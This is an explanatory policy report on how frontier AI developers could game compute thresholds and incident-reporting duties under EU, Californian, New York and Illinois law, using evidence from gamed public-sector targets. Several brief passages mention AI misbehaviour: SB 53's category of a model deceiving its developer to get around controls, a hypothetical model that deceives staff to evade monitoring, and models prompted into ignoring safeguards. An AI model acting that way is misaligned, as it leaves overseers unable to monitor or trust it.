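# How regulated AI firms bend reporting duties and compute thresholds, and how to write and check rules that resist it

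## What the rules require and how firms can bend them

Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have written laws for the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Much of what these laws require is reporting duties, which are legal obligations to tell a regulator or the public about a model, a risk or an incident. The duties usually begin once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train a model. The developer measures that computation, writes much of the safety policy it must follow, and reports on the results. A company that would prefer fewer duties can therefore influence nearly every fact that determines how many it has.

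### Training compute and why lawmakers use it

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters to improve its predictions, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Operations per second, which measure how fast a chip works, would be the car's speed. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 20,000 such chips would need about two months.

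Lawmakers care about training compute because it roughly tracks what a model can do. As developers add compute, along with data and parameters, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, known as a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way the tests are scored. A compute threshold, the amount above which legal duties begin, is also practical to administer. Developers can estimate a model's compute before training starts, others can in principle verify it afterwards, and a threshold that costs millions of dollars to reach leaves out universities and small companies. It is also much more definite than a phrase like "advanced AI".

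Training compute is still only a stand-in for danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time fell below 10^26 operations, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or prompt into ignoring their safeguards than comparable American models. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute budget would. If that pace held, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. A developer that stays below the threshold because it has found a more efficient method is not gaming the rule. The article concludes that a threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it.

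President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, at 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the order that would have required developers to report quarterly on training above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

### The rules in December 2026

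The EU sets the lower compute threshold. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is a "model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations and has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model above that threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. It has heavier duties, and the main one is to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

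New York's RAISE Act was rather different from California's law until an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The details of the New York law below come from two law firms' summaries, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and from the bill trackers PolicyRisk and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which KPMG (2026) describes as based on the other two laws. The Illinois revenue threshold comes from CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, and the date for its most distinctive requirement, a yearly independent audit, comes from Tam's *United States*.

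| Law | Who is covered | What they must report | To whom and by when | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | That a model has met or will meet the threshold; serious incidents | Threshold notice to the Commission without delay, within two weeks at most; incidents to the AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate, without undue delay | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before the first date have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission |
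| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); extra duties for large ones (revenue above $500 million) | All: a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; critical safety incidents. Large only: a safety framework; summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Transparency report online by the time of deployment. Incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Framework online, with material changes published within 30 days. Summaries to the Office every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" | January 2026 | AGORA; Tam |
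| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations) whose models are available in New York; extra duties for large ones (revenue above $500 million) | All: a transparency report; critical safety incidents. Large only: summaries of risk assessments on internal use; a disclosure statement | Transparency report online by the time of deployment. Incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Summaries to the new office every three months. Disclosure statement to the state, renewed every two years | 1 January 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; Davis Wright Tremaine; PolicyRisk; MultiState |
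| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large frontier models (revenue above $500 million) | Safety protocols, including risk assessments; critical safety incidents | Protocols to the public; incidents to the state; independent audit every year | Signed in 2026; audits from 2028 | KPMG; CBS News; Tam |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine, or reasonably believe, that one occurred. Both periods start with an event inside the company, so the deadlines may be closer in practice than they look.

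The set of incidents that firms must report is also narrower than the name "critical safety incident" suggests. SB 53 covers four kinds: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Under this wording, a firm need not report a theft of weights as a theft if nobody is hurt.

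The reliance on developers is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma: legislating early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law responds by generating evidence. It leaves the design of risk management to the companies, which hold much of the expertise, and has government bodies verify their claims. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), which compares the three state laws, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That seems a fair defence of the design, but it also means that the value of the arrangement depends largely on the quality of the reports.

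No federal statute had displaced the state laws by the start of December 2026. The attempts up to then were a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states, a White House legislative framework, and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, which also uses the 10^26 threshold. Its original section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which cover most of the table.

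On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would turn this ban into a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Her Republican co-sponsor had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico story summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a 1 December panel at which neither a state legislator nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. The head of an industry association expected some movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be. A company planning for 2027 should therefore assume that the state deadlines bind.

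### Creative compliance and what it is not

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied how British companies handled tax and accounting rules. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), they described "creative compliance", which means keeping to the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. In a standard accounting example, a company controls another business in practice but arranges the ownership so that the business is not legally a subsidiary. The group's accounts then leave out that business's debts, which gives investors a false picture without breaking any rule. Precise rules are especially exposed to this because they show firms exactly where the limit is, and a compute threshold is about as precise as a legal rule can be.

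Gaming is any way of improving one's standing under a rule or target without serving its aim, whether lawful or not. Evasion is the unlawful kind. For example, a developer violates SB 53 if it discovers a critical safety incident and does not report it within 15 days. Identifying that violation does not require interpreting the law's purpose.

Honest disagreement is harder to tell apart from creative compliance, since both can end with the same model going unreported. The laws leave plenty of room for such disagreement. SB 53 attaches duties to a "substantially modified" model and to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but defines neither phrase. The European Commission has published guidelines on how it reads the AI Act, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, so a provider that disagrees with the Commission may be right.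 A provider that notifies the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP may also argue in the same notice that the model poses no systemic risk, and doing so is ordinary compliance with the Act. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

When a company puts forward a convenient reading of a rule, the regulator should look mostly at the company's conduct: whether it told the regulator about the reading before relying on it, whether it applies the same reading when that works against its interests, and whether it rearranged its training or releases to fit the reading. None of this proves intent, but early disclosure and consistent use suggest that the reading is a legal position rather than an excuse offered only after somebody asked.

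Lobbying is different from bending a rule because it tries to change the rule's text. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, arguing that it risked fragmenting regulation. He signed it anyway, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Even if the trade group was wrong, it was not bending a rule. A large developer that goes without an outside auditor in New York is also following the law. The RAISE Act as introduced would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed the requirement before the bill became law, according to MultiState.

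### Five points at which a rule can bend

A compute-threshold rule sets a threshold, defines what counts toward it, specifies which model and release the total belongs to, holds the developer to a standard, and requires a report. Firms can bend each of these parts. The examples are hypothetical and use California's wording where it matters.

1. The threshold: a developer that had planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations stops at 9.9 × 10^25, with a model almost as capable and no duties under SB 53.
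2. The count: a developer leaves out the computation it spent on generating synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not list among the things to include and the EU's method does.
3. The thing counted: a developer opens a new model to thousands of outside customers and calls the exercise an evaluation, because SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes access given primarily for developing or evaluating a model.
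4. The standard: a developer sees that its next model will reach the danger level at which its safety framework demands stronger safeguards, so it rewrites the framework to raise that level and publishes the change with a justification within 30 days, as the law requires.
5. The report: a developer finds that a model has deceived its staff to get around monitoring, concludes that this did not show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and files nothing.

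Some of these moves might fail in court. The claim that a model was released for evaluation would hold only if evaluation was the "primary" purpose, and a judge could ask what the thousands of customers were doing with the model. Stopping a training run short of the compute threshold is much safer for the company, since SB 53 doesn't forbid training a smaller model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions observers who worry about this "regulatory cliff".

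A developer has no duties under the rules if its only large model stays under the compute threshold, or drops under it through a favourable count. A lenient framework or a narrow reading of "incident" only lightens the duties of a company that is still covered. Outsiders can compare a published framework with last year's version, but the compute total is in the developer's own records. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of both classes of developer. The department must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

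## What public programmes show about gaming

Governments have used numerical targets to manage ambulances, hospitals, schools and job training for decades, and researchers have recorded in some detail how the people subject to those targets responded. Their findings are relevant to AI rules because how people game a target depends a good deal on its design, especially on what it leaves out and who keeps the figures. Drafters can check both before a rule takes effect.

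### Paying for one task out of two

Suppose an employee divides ten hours between two tasks, and the value of the result is the hours spent on the first task multiplied by the hours spent on the second. An even split produces 5 × 5 = 25. If the employer can measure only the first task and pays a bonus for each hour spent on it, the employee spends all ten hours there, and the result is 10 × 0 = 0. Even if the bonus persuades the employee to work two extra hours on that task, the result is still 12 × 0 = 0.

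This example is extreme because the value is the product of the hours. If it were the sum, the bonus would do no harm, and the two extra hours would be a gain. The damage from a partial measure therefore depends on how essential the unmeasured part is to the aim. It also depends on the employee. Someone who refuses, out of professional pride, to give the second task less than two hours would produce 8 × 2 = 16, which is worse than 25 but well above zero.

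*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave this problem its standard form. A "principal" (the employer) pays an "agent" a wage of αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the rate for each unit of it and β is a fixed sum. The agent has two tasks, and an extra hour of work is equally burdensome on either, so the agent will work on both only if both earn the same rate. When nobody can measure the second task, its rate is zero, so to get work on both, the principal must set the rate for the first to zero too. The agent will still do some work for the fixed wage, because the agent dislikes work only beyond a certain amount, and will divide that work as the principal asks.

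Their first formal result concerns a home-remodelling contractor. If the job is worth nothing to the homeowner when the contractor neglects unmeasurable qualities such as attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

Tasks do not always compete so directly. If the agent does some of both, the second task is unmeasurable and the measure of the first is exact, the best rate for the first task is

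B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task. C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of an extra hour on the second task rises as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much that cost rises as the agent does more of the first. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the tasks are unrelated, the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is zero and the best rate is 1. At a ratio of 0.5, the best rate falls to 0.5. If work on the first task makes the second easier, the ratio is negative, and at −0.5 the best rate rises to 1.5. A strong reward for a partial measure can therefore be a good idea if the measured work makes the unmeasured work easier.

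Baker (1992) argues in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that pay based on something other than the principal's real objective generally gives imperfect incentives, and that how imperfect they are depends on how the measure relates to the objective. A measure that tracks the objective well on average may not be enough. For example, training compute is a fair guide to ability across models in general, but a poor guide to the difference in ability between a run just over a threshold and the same run trimmed to fit under it.

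In a review of this literature, Prendergast (1999) predicted that employers will avoid explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where workers have the most room to shift their effort. Lawmakers can't fully follow that example, because a legal duty needs some consequence attached to it, but they can at least work out in advance where firms will shift their effort.

### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

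Researchers first documented three types of gaming in the Soviet Union, where planners set production targets for every state enterprise. Christopher Hood, a scholar of government at Oxford, has used this list. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the three types as follows.

- **Ratchet effects** arise when planners base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who expects to be in the same post next year has a reason not to do too well. The economist Alec Nove observed in 1958 that a wise Soviet director would beat the plan by 5 percent but never by 25.
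- **Threshold effects** arise when everyone faces the same line. Organisations below it try harder, those well above it can afford to slip, and results crowd towards the line. An excellent organisation with a few failures may come out worse than a mediocre one that just gets over.
- **Output distortions** arise when people meet the target at the expense of things that matter but that nobody measures. Soviet factories neglected quality in this way from Stalin's time to Gorbachev's.

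A planner who replaces a common threshold with individual targets based on past results will reduce crowding around the threshold but strengthen the ratchet effect. Switching from individual targets to a common threshold does the opposite. Compute thresholds are common to all developers, so a drafter should expect crowding first. If a regulator also treated each developer's latest safety framework as the minimum for its next one, it would add a ratchet, because a developer that promised a lot this year would have to promise at least as much next time.

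In *Gaming in targetworld* (2006), Hood combined documents with interviews of senior British officials and found all three types of gaming in the target system that Tony Blair's government introduced in 1998. Outsiders can't identify gaming from the reported results alone because, as Bevan and Hood point out, a report that a target was met can look the same in four situations. Performance may be good all round. The organisation may have met the target while its unmeasured work got worse. It may have met the target in a way that defeats the purpose. Or it may have missed the target and hidden the failure, either by exploiting a vague definition or by making up data.

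People can also bend a programme that has no numerical target. Eugene Bardach's *The Implementation Game* (1977) grew out of a study of how California carried out a mental-health reform of the late 1960s. Bardach described what happens after a law passes as a loose set of games among agencies, contractors and local governments, each of which controls something the programme needs. A player can do any of the following without opposing the programme. In "Tokenism", an organisation makes a public show of contributing but delivers very little. In "Piling On", interest groups add their own objectives to a promising new programme. In "Easy Money", contractors take public funds and give back less than the money was worth.

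Bardach advised writing scenarios before the law passes by listing the players, noting what each one controls, and asking what each would do with it in its own interest. This complements Hood's list, which starts from the measure. Under SB 53, for instance, the developer controls the compute records, the incident logs and the text of the safety framework, and a scenario should cover each of them.

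### Ambulances and hospitals in England

From 2001, the Department of Health in England gave each public health care organisation a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood, who call this system "targets and terror", collected the evidence on it up to 2004.

Reported performance improved sharply. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergency calls within eight minutes, but some managed only 40 percent in 1999–2000. Once the target counted towards star ratings, even the worst service got to nearly 70 percent within a year. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming in. Official figures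 showed that by March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting over 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10, 16 and 22 percent, so a general improvement in British medicine is unlikely to explain the English figures.

But some of the ambulance figures were false. Inspectors found evidence that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Such corrections produce a spike at eight minutes in the number of calls, which otherwise declines unevenly as response time increases. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more callers in time. Loose definitions left further room for gaming. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged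 from under 10 percent to over 50 percent across services. It was also unclear when timing was supposed to start, and deadlines for reporting AI incidents have the same problem.

Under the four-hour target, the number of patients leaving emergency departments peaked at four hours, though less dramatically than in the ambulance data (Locker and Mason, 2005, *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments*). Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. That period could be short and known in advance, as with the national monitoring week in March 2003. *Effectiveness of measures to reduce emergency department waiting times* (Munro, Mason and Nicholl, 2006) surveyed every emergency department in England about what it had done in response to that week.

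Other hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the door until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed help for other callers. A separate target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some met it by putting the trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients were through in under four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they were. That gap is large, though some patients may have misremembered.

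Wrong numbers on hospital waiting lists have come from both mistakes and deliberate misreporting. The National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals) had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following established but incorrect procedures made some of the adjustments, while others looked deliberate. When the Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three, so a regulator who treated every error as deliberate would usually have been wrong.

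The worst harm in this evidence came from a large hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients without falsifying any figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and a parliamentary committee thought the true number was probably higher.

Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed their targets at between 7 and 33 percent, depending on the study. They acknowledge that these figures are weakly supported, because nobody audited the performance data systematically and most of the evidence emerged by chance, through particular inquiries or anecdotes.

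### Exit dates, answer sheets and waiting lists in the United States

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, training centres earned bonuses partly for the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left the programme. The centres had some choice over that day because they could keep trainees enrolled for a while after the training ended. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) that centres timed the exits to improve their scores, and that this did some harm to the training.

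James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith tested whether the programme's measures reflected what the training achieved. Researchers had admitted some applicants at random and turned others away, so the three could estimate how training affected later earnings. The short-term measures were a poor guide to that effect. Even a centre that never manipulated a date would have been working towards the wrong target, which is the problem Baker described.

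The manipulation in Chicago's public schools was plainly dishonest. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched for classrooms where test scores moved unexpectedly and pupils' answers formed suspicious patterns. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that the rate responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Checking answer patterns as well as scores helps because someone who alters answer sheets to raise a score doesn't usually consider whether the resulting pattern will look suspicious.

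The 2014 scandal at the US veterans' health service also involved waiting lists. The service aimed to see patients within 14 days, and managers were appraised partly on waiting times. The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reviewed a sample of 226 veterans at the Phoenix hospital. The hospital's data showed an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the inspectors calculated 115. Staff had also left about 1,700 waiting veterans off the official list. They often recorded the first available date as the date the patient had asked for, which cut the recorded wait to almost nothing.

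### Evidence that the four-hour target did good

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman tested whether the English emergency-room target had the harmful side effects its critics predicted. They distinguish effort substitution, in which staff neglect unmeasured work, from gaming, which they define narrowly as making measured performance look better than it is. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England, they found large reductions in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of any of the predicted side effects.

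This result deserves a good deal of weight because Kelman and Friedman covered every hospital trust. Bevan and Hood drew on inquiries, surveys and press reports, which can show that an abuse happened somewhere but are poor evidence of how common it was. Other data also support a large improvement. *Emergency department crowding*, a systematic review, includes an analysis of 735,588 visits to 15 English hospitals over four years, in which the share of patients who left within four hours rose from 83.9 to 96.3 percent.

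Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, also studied the effect on patients. They used the cluster of departures just before the four-hour mark to estimate how the target had changed behaviour. The target shortened the affected waits by 21 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, since doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. Yet mortality fell by 14 percent. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, they report that the groups of patients whose waits fell most also had the largest falls in mortality, while the rise in admissions was not linked to lower mortality in this way. They note that this comparison is not causal.

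These findings mean that a spike just under a time limit can reflect real improvement as well as altered records. A patient who leaves after three hours and 55 minutes, and who would otherwise have waited for five hours, is better off, but looks the same on a chart as one whose record a clerk has altered. The national data for 2007–08 still showed a large spike close to four hours, according to Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E*, although some hospitals were quick enough to show no last-minute rush. Such a spike proves that people are responding to the limit, but someone has to check the underlying records to find out whether they are responding honestly.

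Hospitals' later failure to meet the target also suggests that they could not report whatever they liked. The government lowered the requirement from 98 to 95 percent in 2010, but as of 2019, hospitals nationally had not met even the lower figure since July 2015, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*. Managers who could freely choose their figures would presumably have kept reporting success.

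New Zealand's experience suggests that a target can bring real improvement first and relabelling later. In 2009, its government told hospitals to get 95 percent of emergency patients through the emergency department within six hours. *New Zealand's emergency department target* followed four hospitals from 2006 to 2012 and measured each stay in two ways: as the hospital reported it, and with time in short-stay units added. Patients can remain in these wards for a short time without counting as emergency patients. Reported stays kept falling through 2011 and 2012, but total stays fell only from 2008 to 2010. Most of the later gain came from greater use of the short-stay units. Some of that use may have been good medicine, since patients are usually better off in a ward bed than waiting in a corridor. But the reported figure made hospitals appear to be getting faster after they had stopped.

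### What separates the cases

The English eye clinic and the English emergency departments both had to cut waiting times under the same ratings system. At the eye clinic, new and returning patients competed for the same appointments, so every gain on the target reduced care that nobody was measuring. In the emergency departments, moving patients through faster seems to have been good for them. In the multitask model, C₁₂ is positive in the first case and negative in the second, which probably explains the different results better than any difference in character between the people involved. The equivalent question for AI rules is whether complying also makes a developer safer. Investigating an incident in order to report it probably does, but splitting or shrinking a training run to stay under a threshold probably doesn't.

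Whether people can meet the target honestly also matters. English emergency departments had room to improve, and New Zealand's seem to have had it for about two years. The veterans' service did not have enough appointments to see everyone within 14 days, and its own audit later called the target unattainable. A manager in that position can admit failure or alter the records, and pressure from above makes admitting failure look worse without making the target easier to meet.

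The outright falsehoods occurred mostly where staff recorded facts that outsiders could not easily observe. Ambulance crews logged their own arrival times, and schedulers at the veterans' hospitals entered the date a patient supposedly wanted. The American training centres did not need to falsify anything, because the rules let them choose the date that counted. A model's compute total is just as hard for outsiders to observe.

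Motives also differ. Bevan and Hood sort people and organisations under a target into four groups. "Saints" report their own failures. In 2000, St George's hospital trust in London twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme itself. "Honest triers" don't volunteer their failures, but they don't manipulate the figures either. "Reactive gamers" share the aim but still game the target when they have a reason and a chance. A voter confronted Tony Blair with an example in 2005. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, so many would not book appointments further ahead. "Rational maniacs" reject the aim and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients.

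A target system relies on most of the people it measures being saints or honest triers, who don't game the targets, and on their staying that way. Bevan and Hood expect some of them to start gaming as they learn that honest reporting can lower their ratings. Their evidence suggests that the star ratings had this effect, but it is too patchy to show how large the effect was.

Kelman and Friedman's encouraging finding about emergency rooms may also not carry over to AI. It covers a whole hospital system, where a few bad hospitals might barely affect the overall numbers. The AI laws cover only a handful of developers, and the events they are meant to catch are rare and severe. A good average would not be reassuring if nine developers reported faithfully and the tenth concealed a loss of control.

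### Design features that raise or lower gaming

The easiest protection is to define the measure broadly enough to include the places where people could move the problem. New Zealand's researchers did this when they added the time patients spent in short-stay units, and a target for follow-up appointments might have protected the eye patients. Someone drafting a compute rule can likewise ask where a developer could put computation so that it would not count.

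A brief measuring period that is known in advance encourages temporary effort, as the extra staff and cancelled operations in England showed. Bevan and Hood would make monitoring less predictable. Drivers may know where the speed cameras are, but not which are switched on or exactly what speed triggers them. Secrecy would also have mattered with Shipman. A statistical method could have identified him from past records by 1988, but if he had known the alarm level while he was practising, he would probably have kept his number of victims below it. A legislature can't hide a compute threshold, because developers have to know whether the law covers them, but a regulator can keep secret which reports it will examine closely, and when.

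Someone also has to audit the data, preferably someone with no stake in good results. Soviet supervisors were judged on the same production figures as the factories they supervised, so they tolerated gaming and sometimes encouraged it. Bevan and Hood suspected a similar problem in England, where the government had promised shorter waits and did not look closely at how hospitals achieved them. An AI regulator whose success depends on showing that its law works would also be tempted to tolerate gaming.

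Audits of paperwork miss things that staff know. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip from a member of staff on almost every visit. They think a visit might have exposed the high death rate among children having heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol, because staff there were distressed about it. They therefore recommend combining statistics with random visits.

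Penalties are harder to get right. The Health Foundation's *On targets* advises British policymakers to focus less on penalties and more on helping local organisations to improve, and the results from Chicago support this advice. But ambulance services missed the eight-minute target for years until it counted towards the ratings, and waiting times in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not generally improve without such pressure. If the consequences are weak, organisations may do nothing. One reasonable compromise is to penalise a false report much more heavily than a bad result, so that admitting a failure always brings the smaller penalty.

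Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer who can split up the work should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones, so that the second person has no bonus to chase. In an AI company, this would mean that staff who decide whether an event counts as a critical safety incident should not have pay or promotion tied to launch dates. A law can require this separation, and an inspector can check it from contracts and organisation charts without judging any incidents.

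How the regulator uses the number may matter most. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators that work as "dials", which give a reliable reading, and "tin openers", which only show where to start asking questions. Most indicators are tin openers, and gaming gets worse when governments treat them as dials. A compute threshold that only triggers closer scrutiny is a tin opener. The European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold also gives developers less reason to stop just short of it, since they can still be covered.

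## How the incentives of firms differ from those of public bodies

The ambulance services, hospitals and schools that gamed their targets were mostly public bodies, while the developers that AI laws cover are companies. An English ambulance manager who met the eight-minute target protected his job and escaped public shaming, but he had no claim on any money the service saved and could not move the service abroad. A company's owners keep the money they save by reading a rule in their favour. Whether companies or public bodies comply better depends on the field. In American health care, where public and private organisations often face the same payment rules, private ones have been quicker to exploit them, but in environmental law public bodies have the worse record of compliance.

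### Who keeps the gains and who bears the penalty

James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that government agencies, unlike firms, generally can't keep the money they save, can't hire, fire or buy as they like, and must pursue goals that legislators chose for them. Those goals often conflict or are too vague to measure. Jean Tirole used incentive theory in *The Internal Organization of Government* (1994) to argue that overseers struggle to tie rewards closely to performance when an agency has many goals and nothing comparable to measure it against.

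Avinash Dixit stressed in his 2002 review of incentives in the public sector that agencies also answer to several parties. Suppose a health ministry gives a hospital manager 10 points of credit for each extra patient, while the finance ministry, which pays for the treatment, takes away 8. The manager's net reward is 2 points per patient, although both ministries think they are providing a strong incentive.

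A firm usually has a clearer aim than a public body and more ways to pursue it. Its owners keep what it saves, and competitors that avoid a cost put pressure on it to do the same. The firm can restructure, relocate, go to court or lobby. Firms will therefore probably respond more strongly than public bodies to any rule that affects their finances, whether or not the response serves the rule's purpose.

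Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, start from much the same differences and predict that public bodies will break rules more often than firms. In their model, an organisation complies when complying costs it less than the expected cost of a violation. They assume that the necessary equipment costs everyone the same, but a private firm can usually pass the expense on to its customers, because its competitors have to comply too. The manager of a city water utility has to win political support for higher charges, and may fail.

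Violations are also more dangerous for a firm than for a public body. A firm can lose customers and share value as well as paying a fine, and in bad cases the regulator can put it out of business. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not realistically threaten to close the Navy, and if the EPA fines a city's water utility, the people it is trying to protect end up paying.

Public agencies, like firms, can seek political relief from regulation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a series of administrative and court disputes over environmental laws that blocked its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation. Konisky and Teodoro expect public agencies to succeed in such political appeals more often than firms do.

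### Extra payments for Californian hospitals

In 1990, California began paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) compares how public, non-profit and for-profit hospitals responded to these payments.

The state calculated each hospital's "low-income number", the share of its costs that came from uninsured patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Only hospitals at 25 percent or above received an extra payment for each day of Medicaid care they provided in the following year. The payment started at $240 a day and rose with the hospital's number to $1,052. A hospital just below the threshold, with an average amount of Medicaid care, could gain $3 million a year by attracting a few more poor patients.

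Under the formula, uninsured patients counted towards the 25 percent, but only Medicaid patients brought the daily payment. A hospital that wanted the money therefore had good reason to look for Medicaid patients and little reason to look for uninsured ones.

Duggan followed 397 hospitals, of which 209 were non-profit, 104 for-profit and 84 public in 1990. Medicaid was covering more people during these years, so admissions would have risen anyway. To allow for this, he estimated how many Medicaid patients each hospital would have had if people of the same race from the same postal area had kept going to the same hospitals. He then checked whether hospitals above the threshold or within reach of it changed more than others after the programme began.

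Among for-profit hospitals, those above or near the threshold gained about 540 more Medicaid patients a year than the rest. Non-profits responded about as strongly. Public hospitals hardly responded and lost patients to private ones. The public hospitals' share of California's Medicaid patients fell from 42.5 percent in 1990 to 29.3 percent in 1995, while their share of uninsured patients rose from 37.6 to 48 percent. Private hospitals' income from the programme more than tripled over five years, from about $87 million to $285 million.

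Public hospitals had nothing to gain from seeking the payments, because local governments cut their subsidies by about $100 for every $100 they received from the programme. Their managers were therefore not necessarily more principled. Economists say that such an organisation has a "soft budget constraint", which usually means that a government will cover its losses, but here the government also took its gains.

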